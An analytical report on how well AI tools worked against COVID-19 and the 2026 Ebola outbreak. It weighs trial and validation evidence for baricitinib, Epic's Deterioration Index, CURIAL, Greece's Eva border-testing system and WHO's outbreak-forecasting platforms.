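ContagionLive's *Arguing the case for clinical testing of baricitinib for COVID-19* reports that rheumatologists in Lombardy, the centre of Italy's first outbreak, who knew the drug well, warned that it could interfere with interferon, which the body uses to fight viruses. This was a serious concern, and the early evidence in favour of the drug could not resolve it. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* (2020) reported that a small series of patients recovered and that their virus levels fell quickly. But virus levels fall in most patients anyway, and nobody knew how these patients would have done without the drug.

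### Baricitinib in trials

The first large test was ACTT-2, a US government-funded trial that compared baricitinib plus remdesivir with a placebo plus remdesivir. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The trial enrolled 1,033 patients at 67 hospitals in eight countries between 8 May and 1 July 2020. Kalil, Patterson and colleagues (2021) report in *Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19* that half of the patients had recovered by day 7 with baricitinib and by day 8 without it. Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, half had recovered by day 10 with baricitinib and by day 18 without it. Fewer patients on baricitinib caught a new infection (5.9% against 11.2%), which was reassuring given the warning from Lombardy.

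ACTT-2 did not settle whether baricitinib saves lives. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health noted in a January 2021 appraisal that the trial measured many secondary outcomes without correcting for their number, so some could look good by chance. The trial also did not allow dexamethasone as a treatment for COVID-19. By the time the results came out, hospitals were using the steroid routinely and needed to know whether adding baricitinib would bring any further benefit.

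COV-BARRIER helped with that question, because 79% of its patients were on steroids. The trial, funded by Eli Lilly, gave baricitinib or a placebo to 1,525 patients at 101 centres in 12 countries, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Rheumatoid arthritis drug combined with standard of care may help reduce mortality* (2021). The main outcome was whether patients came to need high-flow oxygen or a ventilator, or died. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*, the report of a later trial, notes that COV-BARRIER did not show a difference on this outcome. But 62 patients died with baricitinib and 100 with the placebo. Death matters more than the outcome Lilly had chosen, but a striking secondary result after a failed main one deserves some suspicion because, like the best score among many models, it may stand out by chance.

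RECOVERY added baricitinib in February 2021 and assigned 8,156 patients by the end of the year, 95% of them already on steroids.

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days with baricitinib | Died within 28 days without it | Reduction in risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% | 35% (−9% to 61%) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% | 38% (17% to 54%) |
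| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12.4% | 13.6% | 13% (1% to 23%) |

A negative figure means more deaths with the drug. RECOVERY's reduction is adjusted for age because the baricitinib group was slightly older by chance. Doctors and patients in RECOVERY knew who was getting the drug, which could bias judgements about symptoms but would hardly affect a count of deaths.

Abani and colleagues also combined all nine finished trials of JAK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes baricitinib. The combined results of the eight earlier trials had suggested a 43% reduction in deaths, but adding RECOVERY lowered the figure to 20%. If about 14% of patients would otherwise die, a 20% reduction means about 27 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and the 13% reduction in RECOVERY alone means about 18. Either would be a real benefit, and hospitals could easily get the pill.

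It isn't clear why the effect shrank. Abani and colleagues suggest chance, a broader mix of patients and differences in other treatments. A gap this large between RECOVERY and the earlier trials would arise by chance alone about once in 800 times, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Regulators acted on baricitinib before RECOVERY reported its results. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the drug for emergency use with remdesivir on 19 November 2020, largely because of the ACTT-2 trial, and dropped the requirement for remdesivir in July 2021. The World Health Organization strongly recommended baricitinib for severe cases in January 2022.

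### How much credit the AI deserves

In early 2020, BenevolentAI publicly proposed baricitinib as a COVID-19 treatment before anyone had tested it against the disease. The company also gave its reasons, which let others challenge them. Independent researchers later tested the drug on thousands of patients and found that it saves lives. Very few other AI claims from that period have a comparable record.

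Baricitinib probably helped mainly by dampening inflammation, which is why doctors were already prescribing it for arthritis. Trials of dexamethasone had shown that dampening inflammation saves lives in severe COVID-19. A rheumatologist could have suggested baricitinib without a knowledge graph, and doctors in Wuhan started a small trial of ruxolitinib, another JAK inhibitor, in February 2020.

No trial has confirmed the less obvious prediction, that baricitinib would also keep the virus out of cells. This prediction, too, relied on a known fact. *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that researchers had reported in 2016 that baricitinib binds strongly to AAK1. The AI helped to connect that finding to a new virus. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which the drug had an antiviral effect in small clumps of human liver cells, but RECOVERY did not measure virus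 levels. If blocking entry mattered much, baricitinib should have outperformed other JAK inhibitors that bind to AAK1 weakly or not at all. In the combined trial results, JAK inhibitors as a group reduced deaths by 20% and baricitinib by 19%. This is only weak evidence against an effect from blocking entry, because the trials of the other drugs were small.

Another trial, ACTT-4, compared baricitinib with dexamethasone in patients who all received remdesivir, and found the two equally good. COV-BARRIER added baricitinib to steroids, without remdesivir, and found a further benefit. These results don't conflict, because a drug can work as well as a steroid and still add to its benefit when the two are combined. Smith and colleagues speculate that baricitinib had the antiviral effect in COV-BARRIER that remdesivir had in ACTT-4, but the results don't need that explanation.

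BenevolentAI's description of the AI's role also changed. In a comment published on 27 February 2020, Stebbing and colleagues (2020) wrote that the graph, "queried by a suite of algorithms", had made it possible to identify the target and the drug. The 2021 account instead emphasises how much people guided the search by choosing the topics, noticing the endocytosis cluster and picking baricitinib out of 16 drugs. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a critical review, credits the AI with speeding up the search for a hypothesis by linking known pharmacology to the disease. That seems right, and the added speed has some value in a pandemic.

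The best-known success of this approach is a poor guide to how well it works overall. When many teams publish lists of drugs, some lists will contain one that works, and people will remember those. Smith and colleagues mention another team's knowledge graph, which produced a list of 41 approved drugs. The list included steroids, which worked, and hydroxychloroquine, which did not, and Smith and colleagues knew of no randomised trials of the rest. A doctor with that list in March 2020 could not have known which of the two would work.

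The speed of the search also made little difference to when doctors had a firm answer. The search took two days, but ACTT-2 began enrolling three months later, and RECOVERY began testing baricitinib a year after the letter in The Lancet.

### COVID Moonshot and ensitrelvir

COVID Moonshot set out to design a new molecule instead of repurposing an old one. It began in March 2020, after scientists at Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, had found small chemical fragments that stick to the main protease. The project asked chemists everywhere to propose molecules that built on those fragments. Machine learning helped choose among the proposals and plan how to make the molecules, and volunteers' home computers simulated how tightly the molecules would bind.

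The project published its main results in Science in November 2023, and anyone may use the data. Volunteers and staff had submitted more than 18,000 designs, and laboratories had made more than 2,400 of them. The best were potent blockers of the protease, but after more than three and a half years, none of the molecules had reached a trial in people. The project relied on donated work and grants, so its pace reflects its funding as much as its method.

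The Japanese drug company Shionogi developed ensitrelvir with similar tools. It used docking to search its own collection of compounds and tested the best-scoring 300 or so on the protease. The hit it developed blocked half of the protease's activity at 8.6 micromolar. Chemists then used the protease's structure to improve the molecule until it had the same effect at 0.013 micromolar, a concentration more than 600 times lower. The Moonshot team says that Shionogi's search drew in part on structures the project had shared. The docking scores were useful here because the company used them to choose what to test, and because most of the improvement came afterwards in the laboratory.

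Shionogi gave ensitrelvir to the first volunteers in July 2021, and Japan granted emergency approval in November 2022. In a trial in Asia, people with mild or moderate COVID-19 lost their main symptoms after about seven days with the drug and eight with a placebo. A later international trial missed its main goal of showing that a longer list of symptoms cleared up sooner with the drug. The drug did better at prevention. In a trial of about 2,000 people who lived with an infected person, 2.9% developed COVID-19 with ensitrelvir and 9.0% with a placebo.

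Nirmatrelvir, Pfizer's drug against the same enzyme, reached American patients in December 2021, eleven months before ensitrelvir's approval in Japan. Pfizer had started from a compound it made after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and this head start helped more than any search method available in 2020 could have.

### AI-designed drugs in 2026

The most advanced drug from generative AI, which produces new designs instead of ranking existing ones, is rentosertib. It is not for COVID-19 but for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. In July, Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial, the large randomised test that normally comes before approval. On 9 September, the company said that the first patient had received a dose and called the trial the first of its kind for a drug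 driven by generative AI.

The company used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. This is a bolder use of AI than the search that found baricitinib, because both the drug and its use for this disease were new. The evidence so far comes from a Phase 2a trial in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. The apparent benefit of JAK inhibitors in COVID-19 fell from 43% to 20% once a much larger trial was included, which is a good reason to expect a smaller effect in Phase 3.

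"First" also depends on the definition. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Nimbus and Schrödinger found with physics-based simulation and some machine learning, entered Phase 3 in 2023. Insilico's claim covers only generative AI.

Rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Insilico chose the molecule as its candidate in early 2021, so even on that schedule the drug would reach patients eight or nine years after it was chosen.

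## AI systems used during the pandemic

The drug baricitinib went through randomised trials before it became a standard COVID-19 treatment. Hospitals and governments could use AI software without such trials, and many did. In the summer of 2021, MIT Technology Review published an article on the hundreds of AI tools developed for COVID-19, under a headline that ended "None of them helped." The systems with the best records of actual use include two outbreak-alert services, an American hospital warning score, a British screening test and a Greek system for testing travellers. Their results only partly support the headline.

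### HealthMap and BlueDot

BlueDot, a Canadian company, claimed to have detected the outbreak before the official warnings. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, and ProMED were also watching for new diseases. HealthMap automatically scans online news and social media, while ProMED relies on volunteer experts. The timeline comes from the Associated Press and Fortune (2020).

| Time in Boston | Event |
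|---|---|
| 30 December 2019, about 7 p.m. | Marjorie Pollack, ProMED's deputy editor, starts preparing an alert after an email about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
| 30 December, 11:12 p.m. | HealthMap sends an alert and rates its seriousness 3 out of 5 |
| 30 December, about 11:40 p.m. | ProMED publishes a more detailed report |
| 31 December | BlueDot issues its warning |

HealthMap issued its alert about half an hour before ProMED, but HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise how important it was. The Associated Press credits people, not software, with understanding the threat and getting health authorities to respond. BlueDot, which uses ProMED's reports as one of its sources, issued its alert after both HealthMap and ProMED.

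The software also depended on people in Wuhan, because a program that scans text can find a report quickly, but only after someone has written it. The email to Pollack linked to a forum post about a notice from the city's health agency, so local officials already knew of the cases.

BlueDot had earlier evidence for its method. University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* describes a backtest on 37 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) reported between July 2017 and June 2018. The system detected 31 of them, on average 43 days before the official announcement. That sounds far better than its performance in December 2019, mainly because official announcements are a slow baseline. BlueDot had no lead over ProMED. The detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

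An extra half hour made little difference. Wuhan stopped outbound flights in late January, more than three weeks after the alerts. Its mayor estimated that five million people had left by then.

BlueDot's work on flights was more useful. In early January its founder, Kamran Khan, and the Toronto physician Isaac Bogoch used airline data to find the places outside mainland China that received the most passengers from Wuhan. Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong ranked highest, and cases appeared there within days. This forecast could help a government decide where to screen passengers, although ranking places by passenger numbers depends more on good data than on AI.

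### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic sells the electronic record systems that many large American hospitals use. Its Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100 that the software recalculates every 15 minutes from a patient's age, vital signs, blood results and nurses' assessments. A high score indicates that the patient may soon need intensive care or emergency treatment, or die. Epic developed the index with records from 2012 to 2016, before COVID-19 existed.

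In Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, published on 22 April 2020, a doctor said the company's model was "helping save lives". Two days later, the news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the model on COVID-19 patients while many still struggled to validate it, according to a summary by KFF Health News. Epic later said that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and cited a study from six health systems.

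Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, found no peer-reviewed test of Epic's deterioration index in any group of patients. Epic had not published the model's parameters, and hospitals were using very different thresholds. The researchers tested the index on 392 COVID-19 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between March and May 2020. In 103 of these admissions, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

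Doctors at Michigan could not see the scores, so the scores could not bias the test by influencing care. If doctors move a patient to intensive care because of a high score, and the study counts that move as deterioration, the alert is recorded as correct even if the patient's condition did not worsen. If doctors respond to the score with treatment that prevents deterioration, a correct alert is recorded as a false one.

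The index's AUC was 0.79. At a threshold of 68.8, it flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated. But it flagged only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated, missing about 63. Half of the warnings came at least 24 hours before deterioration, and a quarter came less than an hour and a half before. Singh and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing results from the same patients, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse at another hospital.

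Hospitals short of beds also wanted to know whom they could safely move to a field hospital. For patients still in hospital after 48 hours, the AUC fell to 0.65. Even in a small group whose scores had stayed low throughout those two days, one patient in ten later deteriorated. (The paper gives the group's size as 14 patients and as 13% of 286, which can't both be right.)

Later tests support Epic's figures for how well the index ranks patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies, most of them not about COVID-19, and found an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests. Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.65, well below the reported range of 0.76 to 0.83.

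The index's results for COVID-19 patients were less consistent. It had AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80 in two groups from Michigan, but *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* reports an AUC of 0.63 in a third group. MCURES, an alternative index, scored 0.80 in the same comparison. Michigan Engineering's *Open-source patient model tops industry standard* (2022) likewise reports that the university's open-source model was over 21% more accurate than Epic's at 12 other hospital centres.

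The deterioration index's measured accuracy also depends on how its scores are counted. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, examined more than five million scores from 13,737 patients, or over 360 per patient. The index ranked patients acceptably when each score counted separately, but poorly when each hospital stay counted once. The second result matters more to a doctor, because many correct scores for one patient still help only that patient. Patel and colleagues did not include this study in their pooled figure.

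None of these accuracy figures can support the claim about saving lives. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a 2024 study, cites a systematic review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients to test an early warning score. In that trial, the score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care.

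### CURIAL

Doctors in British emergency departments had to decide where to put patients before their PCR results arrived. Researchers in Oxford developed CURIAL to help doctors rule out COVID-19 using routine blood tests and vital signs. *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster version, CURIAL-Rapide, which needs only vital signs and a bedside blood count.

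The training data had a familiar weakness, because the 701 infected patients came from the first wave, while the 114,957 uninfected ones had all come to hospital before the pandemic. A model could therefore learn differences between the two periods. But the team tested CURIAL on infected and uninfected patients who arrived during the pandemic, including 49,366 admissions at three hospital groups outside Oxford, and a model that had learned only those differences would have failed to tell these patients apart.

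CURIAL-Rapide's AUC was between 0.836 and 0.854 across the test sites, but its threshold did not transfer as well. The researchers had set the threshold during training to catch 90% of infections, and with it the model caught about 84% in Portsmouth and 74% in Bedfordshire.

The team also compared the model with lateral flow tests, the rapid swab tests already in use at hospitals. Among 3,207 Oxford admissions, lateral flow tests caught 57% of infections. Treating patients as suspected cases if either the swab or CURIAL-Rapide was positive raised this to 88%. CURIAL-Rapide flagged 20% of uninfected patients, and a second test that flagged 20% of all patients at random would have raised sensitivity only to about 66%. Most of the gain was real, but hospitals would have had to hold several hundred uninfected patients in a separate area until their PCR results came back.

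From February to May 2021, the researchers ran CURIAL-Rapide in the emergency department of Oxford's John Radcliffe Hospital. They enrolled 520 patients, of whom 436 had a PCR test and only ten tested positive.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time from arrival to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIAL-Rapide | 87.5% | 85.4% | 45 minutes |
| First doctor's judgement | 75.0% | 85.1% | not reported |
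| Lateral flow test | 50.0% | 100% | 61 minutes |

PCR, the reference test, took a median of 7 hours 37 minutes. The speed is the firmest result, although much of it came from the bedside blood analyser. The sensitivity figures are very imprecise because they are based on eight infected patients. They correspond to seven, six and four patients detected, with the model detecting one more than the doctors.

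Soltan and colleagues emphasise that the model correctly cleared 31 of the 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had sent to the area for suspected cases. This comparison is one-sided because it omits the uninfected patients whom doctors had correctly cleared but the model flagged. The published percentages imply that the model wrongly flagged 52 patients in total. Of these, 22 were among the 53 whom doctors had also misjudged, so the other 30 were patients the doctors had correctly cleared. Replacing the doctors' judgement with the model's would therefore have reduced the number of uninfected patients sent to the area by one, from 53 to 52.

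Of the patients the model cleared, 99.7% were uninfected, but so were about 98% of all the patients with a PCR result.

Doctors did not see CURIAL-Rapide's predictions during this study. This was a sensible precaution and kept the comparison with doctors fair, but the study therefore could not measure whether using the model would get patients to a ward sooner or prevent infections in hospital.

### How Eva chose travellers to test

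Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 but could test only a minority of them. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva selected travellers for PCR tests at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Eva worked. The system used reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program uses the results of earlier decisions to improve later ones.

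Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. Eva sorted travellers into groups by country, and made a separate group for any region with a clearly higher infection rate. Eva also collected age and gender, but they never improved its predictions that summer, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) lists both among the data Eva used.

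Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so a single positive result could make a small group look dangerous. Eva reduced this problem by combining each group's results from the past two weeks with the average for similar countries:

estimated prevalence = (a + positive tests) / (m + all tests),

where the average counts as m extra tests with a positives among them. Suppose a is 1 and m is 500, an average of 0.2%. A small country with one positive in 100 tests has a raw rate of 1%, but Eva's estimate would be 2/600, or 0.33%. A large country with 100 positives in 10,000 tests also has a raw rate of 1%, and its estimate would stay close to that, at 0.96%.

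The next problem was how to divide the tests between groups. Suppose group A has an estimated prevalence of 0.4% from 5,000 tests, and group B has 0.3% from 200. Testing only A would find the most infections today if the estimates are right. But B's true prevalence could be 1%, and only more tests of B would reveal that. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds.

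Eva gave every group an index that combined its estimated prevalence with a bonus for uncertainty. The index is the prevalence that a group whose prevalence was known exactly would need for a test there to be as valuable as a test in the uncertain group, given that the system can switch groups after seeing the result. Eva assigned each test to the group with the highest index among those that still had untested travellers and an entry point with tests left.

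Results took up to two days, and Eva had to assign thousands of tests each morning. Without new results the indexes would not change, so Eva would keep assigning tests to the same group until it had no travellers left to test. The researchers made Eva update a group as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. For each test in a group with an estimated prevalence of 0.3%, Eva added 0.003 of a positive result and 0.997 of a negative one. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the group's index fell and Eva could assign tests to other groups.

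After an adjustment period in August, Eva allocated about 40% of tests to travellers whom a system designed only to find current infections would not have selected. The average estimated prevalence among the people Eva tested was about 20% lower than it would have been under such a system. Greece accepted finding fewer infections to avoid missing a new outbreak among travellers it had stopped testing.

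### How much Eva gained over random testing

Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, but Bastani and colleagues could estimate how many infections it would have found because Eva chose travellers at random within each group. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies the number of infections found in each group by the chance that a traveller in that group would be tested under random testing, then divides by the chance under Eva. The table gives an invented example in which each policy tests 1,000 of 5,000 travellers.

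| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Tested by Eva | 500 (50%) | 500 (12.5%) |
| Infections Eva finds | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of a random test | 20% | 20% |
| Infections random testing would find | 10 × 20/50 = 4 | 2 × 20/12.5 = 3.2 |

Eva finds 12 infections, 1.67 times the 7.2 that random testing would find on average. The calculation doesn't depend on whether Eva's prevalence estimates were right, but it does require that people within each group were selected for testing at random. Border guards also chose some people to test, but these made up only 0.6% of arrivals, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

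The researchers used the same method to compare Eva with policies that chose travellers according to published figures for their home country.

| Alternative policy | Eva's finds relative to it, August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests that were positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Eva helped less in October because there were fewer travellers and Greece could test 31% of them, compared with 18% in the peak season. Choosing whom to test matters less when a larger share of travellers is tested. The estimates are fairly uncertain. If the margins in the paper are standard deviations, as its wording suggests, the estimate of 1.85 has a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Eva's October advantage over the policies that used published figures could be due to chance.

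Published figures were a poor guide to infection among travellers. Models that used cases, deaths and testing rates to identify countries whose travellers had a prevalence above 0.5% did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. This result may make the figures look less useful than they were, because the models were scored against Eva's own estimates, and errors in those estimates would lower any model's score. Published case counts also typically lagged behind infections among travellers by about nine days.

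Eva's estimates also helped the government decide when to require a negative test before departure. The researchers estimate that these early decisions kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number caught with Eva. People made the final decisions, partly because the requirement reduced travel from a country by about 39%.

This is strong evidence that Eva found more infected travellers with the same number of tests. But the comparisons don't show how much the bandit method itself contributed, since a simpler rule using the same border results might have done nearly as well. They also don't measure how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece. Eva was unusual in being used in practice. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a later review, found that most studies of such methods relied on simulations and that few had addressed large problems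 in practice.

### Undisclosed use and vendor secrecy

Bastani's team and the Oxford researchers published their methods and results. Many other systems have no such record, so nobody knows how many hospitals used AI on COVID-19 patients. MedCity News contacted 80 American hospitals in early 2021, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. The share among all 80 could be anywhere from 15% to 83%, depending on the hospitals that didn't reply.

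Laure Wynants, who led the BMJ's living review of prediction models, told MIT Technology Review that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with AI vendors. Doctors sometimes said they weren't allowed to tell her which software they used. Other hospitals described a tool as for research only, which made it hard to know how much doctors relied on it. Wynants also asked a company selling deep-learning software about its methods and got no reply. She later found several published models by researchers with ties to the company, all at high risk of bias, but could not find out whether the product used any of them.

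Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, but they could disclose test results without revealing the model. Singh's team tested Epic's index without seeing its parameters, because the hospital had access to its scores. Secrecy about where hospitals used a tool does more harm, because it prevents researchers from looking for patients the tool may have hurt.

### Whether any of them helped

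Two of the three sources behind the MIT Technology Review headline were reviews of published models, one by Wynants and colleagues and the other by Roberts and colleagues. Few of the studies reviewed had measured what happened to patients when doctors used a model, so the reviews could show that evidence of benefit was missing but not that every tool had failed.

The third source was a report published in June 2021 by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. It summarised workshops from late 2020, where the clear consensus was that AI had made little, if any, difference to the fight against COVID-19. The participants' view deserves attention because they were close to the work and had little reason to play down their own field. However, it was expert opinion rather than a measurement of AI's effect, and the workshops took place before the Oxford trial run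 of CURIAL-Rapide and the large trials that confirmed baricitinib's benefit.

Eva helped Greece find infected travellers, and an AI-assisted search pointed to baricitinib early, so the article's claim that "none of them helped" is wrong about AI as a whole. But the article was mostly about hospital tools for diagnosis and prediction, and it is well supported that, by mid-2021, there was no good evidence that any of these had improved patients' health. The 4C Mortality Score and CURIAL made useful predictions, but accurate predictions help patients only if doctors act on them and the action works. Wynants feared that some tools "may have harmed patients", but harm is as hard to establish as benefit.

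Comparing a hospital's results before and after it introduced a tool can't show whether the tool helped patients. Between Britain's first wave and the following winter, the death rate among hospital patients with COVID-19 fell while steroids came into routine use. A hospital that switched on an alert system between the two periods would probably have seen its death rate fall even if staff ignored the alerts. Comparing patients who triggered an alert with those who didn't is no better, because the sickest patients trigger alerts. Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold is fairer, because they should be nearly alike, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

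Randomisation would have been quite easy with software like Epic's, which already calculates a score for every patient. Hospitals could have shown doctors the scores for a random half of patients. In Singh's study, about 9% of patients died in hospital. At that rate, a trial with the 16,000 patients Epic mentioned would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate to about 7.7%.

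## AI tools for outbreaks and disasters since COVID-19

In 2026, health workers used AI tools against an Ebola outbreak that killed thousands of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and American forecasters used AI models to predict hurricane paths. The hurricane models have much better evidence behind them than most tools offered in 2020. The evidence for outbreak tools has improved less. Researchers have begun to measure how accurately AI extracts facts from outbreak reports, but the boldest claims, that AI gives earlier warning, still come mostly from organisations that run the tools or raise money for them. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports that two physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, complain in the American Journal of Public Health that many AI tools have entered public health while validation standards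 remain fragmented.

### A warning about Uganda

On 15 May 2026, a laboratory in Kinshasa reported Ebola in Ituri, a conflict-affected province in the north-east of the DRC. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. It had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November.

On the day of the laboratory report, WHO's AI platform, the Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX), estimated an 80% chance of spread to neighbouring Uganda, according to the WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026). PDX combines disease reports with data on risk factors such as deforestation, the bushmeat trade and people's movements. Tests in Uganda then confirmed two further cases and one death. The foundation, which raises money for WHO, concluded that the signal "had proved its strength".

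One correct forecast is weak evidence. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens. PDX's 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and a 100% forecast a perfect 0, so after a single event the most overconfident forecaster can have the best score. A longer record is more informative because about 16 of 20 warnings at 80% should come true. If the real rate were only 60%, 16 or more would come true about 5% of the time.

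PDX could build such a record fairly quickly. WHO was dealing with more than 90 outbreaks across Africa in June, and each is a chance to test a prediction of where the disease will spread next. Outsiders could score the system if WHO published every warning with its date, including warnings that were not followed by spread. They would also need a baseline for comparison. Ituri borders Uganda, so a rule that any outbreak in a border province will cross the border might have done just as well.

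It is also unclear how much of the 80% was a prediction. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, that genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February. Infected people may already have been in Uganda when PDX issued its warning. Such a warning is still useful because it can prompt a government to look for cases, but estimating where a virus has already spread is a different task from forecasting its spread.

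### Two days, 24 hours and three months

Etien Luc Koua manages health emergency intelligence for WHO's African region. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Koua explains how epidemic intelligence has cut the time needed to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. One of the main tools is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for signs of unusual illness. Of the region's 47 countries, 44 use EIOS.

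Even if that figure is correct, it could be a poor guide to how quickly the most important outbreaks are detected. If health authorities detected 89 outbreaks in one day each and a 90th in 90 days, the average would be about two days. The figure also depends on whether the days are counted from the first infection, the first death or the first news report. In 2026, the DRC detected Ebola between 76 and 103 days after the outbreak began, depending on when in February the virus started to spread.

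Better scanning might not have shortened that delay much. Doctors attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid, and the first Ebola tests were designed to detect the more common virus. EIOS, like BlueDot, can find a report only after someone writes it, and a few more cases of apparent malaria would be unlikely to make the news in eastern Congo. The WHO Foundation acknowledges that PDX cannot diagnose an outbreak and that only laboratory tests can identify the virus.

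Even a real drop from seven days to two might not be due to AI. Koua also describes more laboratories, new test kits and a phone-based system for managing alerts, any of which could speed up detection.

In October 2026, WHO (2026) set a much more demanding goal in the new five-year strategy for its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence. By 2030, it wants every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. The hub also runs EIOS, so software that scans reports has an obvious role. But 24 hours is only a target, and it applies to a whole country's performance, including its clinics and laboratories. A program might flag a cluster of unexplained deaths within minutes, but someone still has to take a sample to a laboratory that has the right test.

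Progress towards the target will also be hard to measure. WHO learned only months later, from sequencing, when the Ebola outbreak had started. The statistics will therefore include the worst delays late and omit any threats that nobody detects.

### Other tools in the Ebola response

AI also helped with paperwork. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that a situation report took an hour instead of a day, and the headline of its Spanish edition, *La IA optimiza la respuesta contra el ébola en la RDC* (2026), names WHO and the AI company Anthropic. The claim is modest and believable, since current language models summarise documents well. But as with Alibaba's 20-second scan reader, the computer's speed doesn't show how much time staff save, since they might spend the rest of the day correcting the report.

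Another tool, EPiC, uses age, symptoms and a laboratory measure related to the amount of virus to estimate which children with Ebola are in most danger. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists identify children most at risk from Ebola* (2026) reports that researchers built it from the records of 579 children in West Africa and tested it on 74 children from a later outbreak in the DRC. It distinguished survivors from those who died about equally well in both groups. Few of the early COVID-19 models had a proper external validation like this, in a different country and epidemic.

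But the test included only 74 children, and both outbreaks involved the more common Ebola virus. EPiC might work equally well for Bundibugyo virus, or its probabilities might be badly off, as those from COVID-19 risk scores were when the scores were used in other countries. The laboratory measure can also vary between test kits. The research dates from 2022, so checking EPiC on a new group of patients could have started as soon as treatment centres had recorded enough outcomes.

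The use of phone data to predict spread is at an earlier stage. Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* describes an analysis of the outbreak's first phase, published in November. The analysis suggests that records of people's movements could help predict where the virus will go. It looked at spread that had already happened, so the natural next step is to publish a ranked list of the health zones most likely to report their first case and check it against later reports. The virus had reached 67 zones by early November, so this check would not take long.

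Nobody yet knows what difference any of these tools made to the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) records that 335 (65%) of the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and 3 November occurred in communities rather than treatment centres, and treats this high share as a sign of trouble in finding cases early. The region has unpaid health workers on strike, armed groups and widespread distrust, so it would be unfair to blame software for this trouble and equally hard to credit it with any success. Cullinan's *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that four months into the response, nobody could say for sure how many agencies were taking part or how many people they employed.

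### Programs that read outbreak reports

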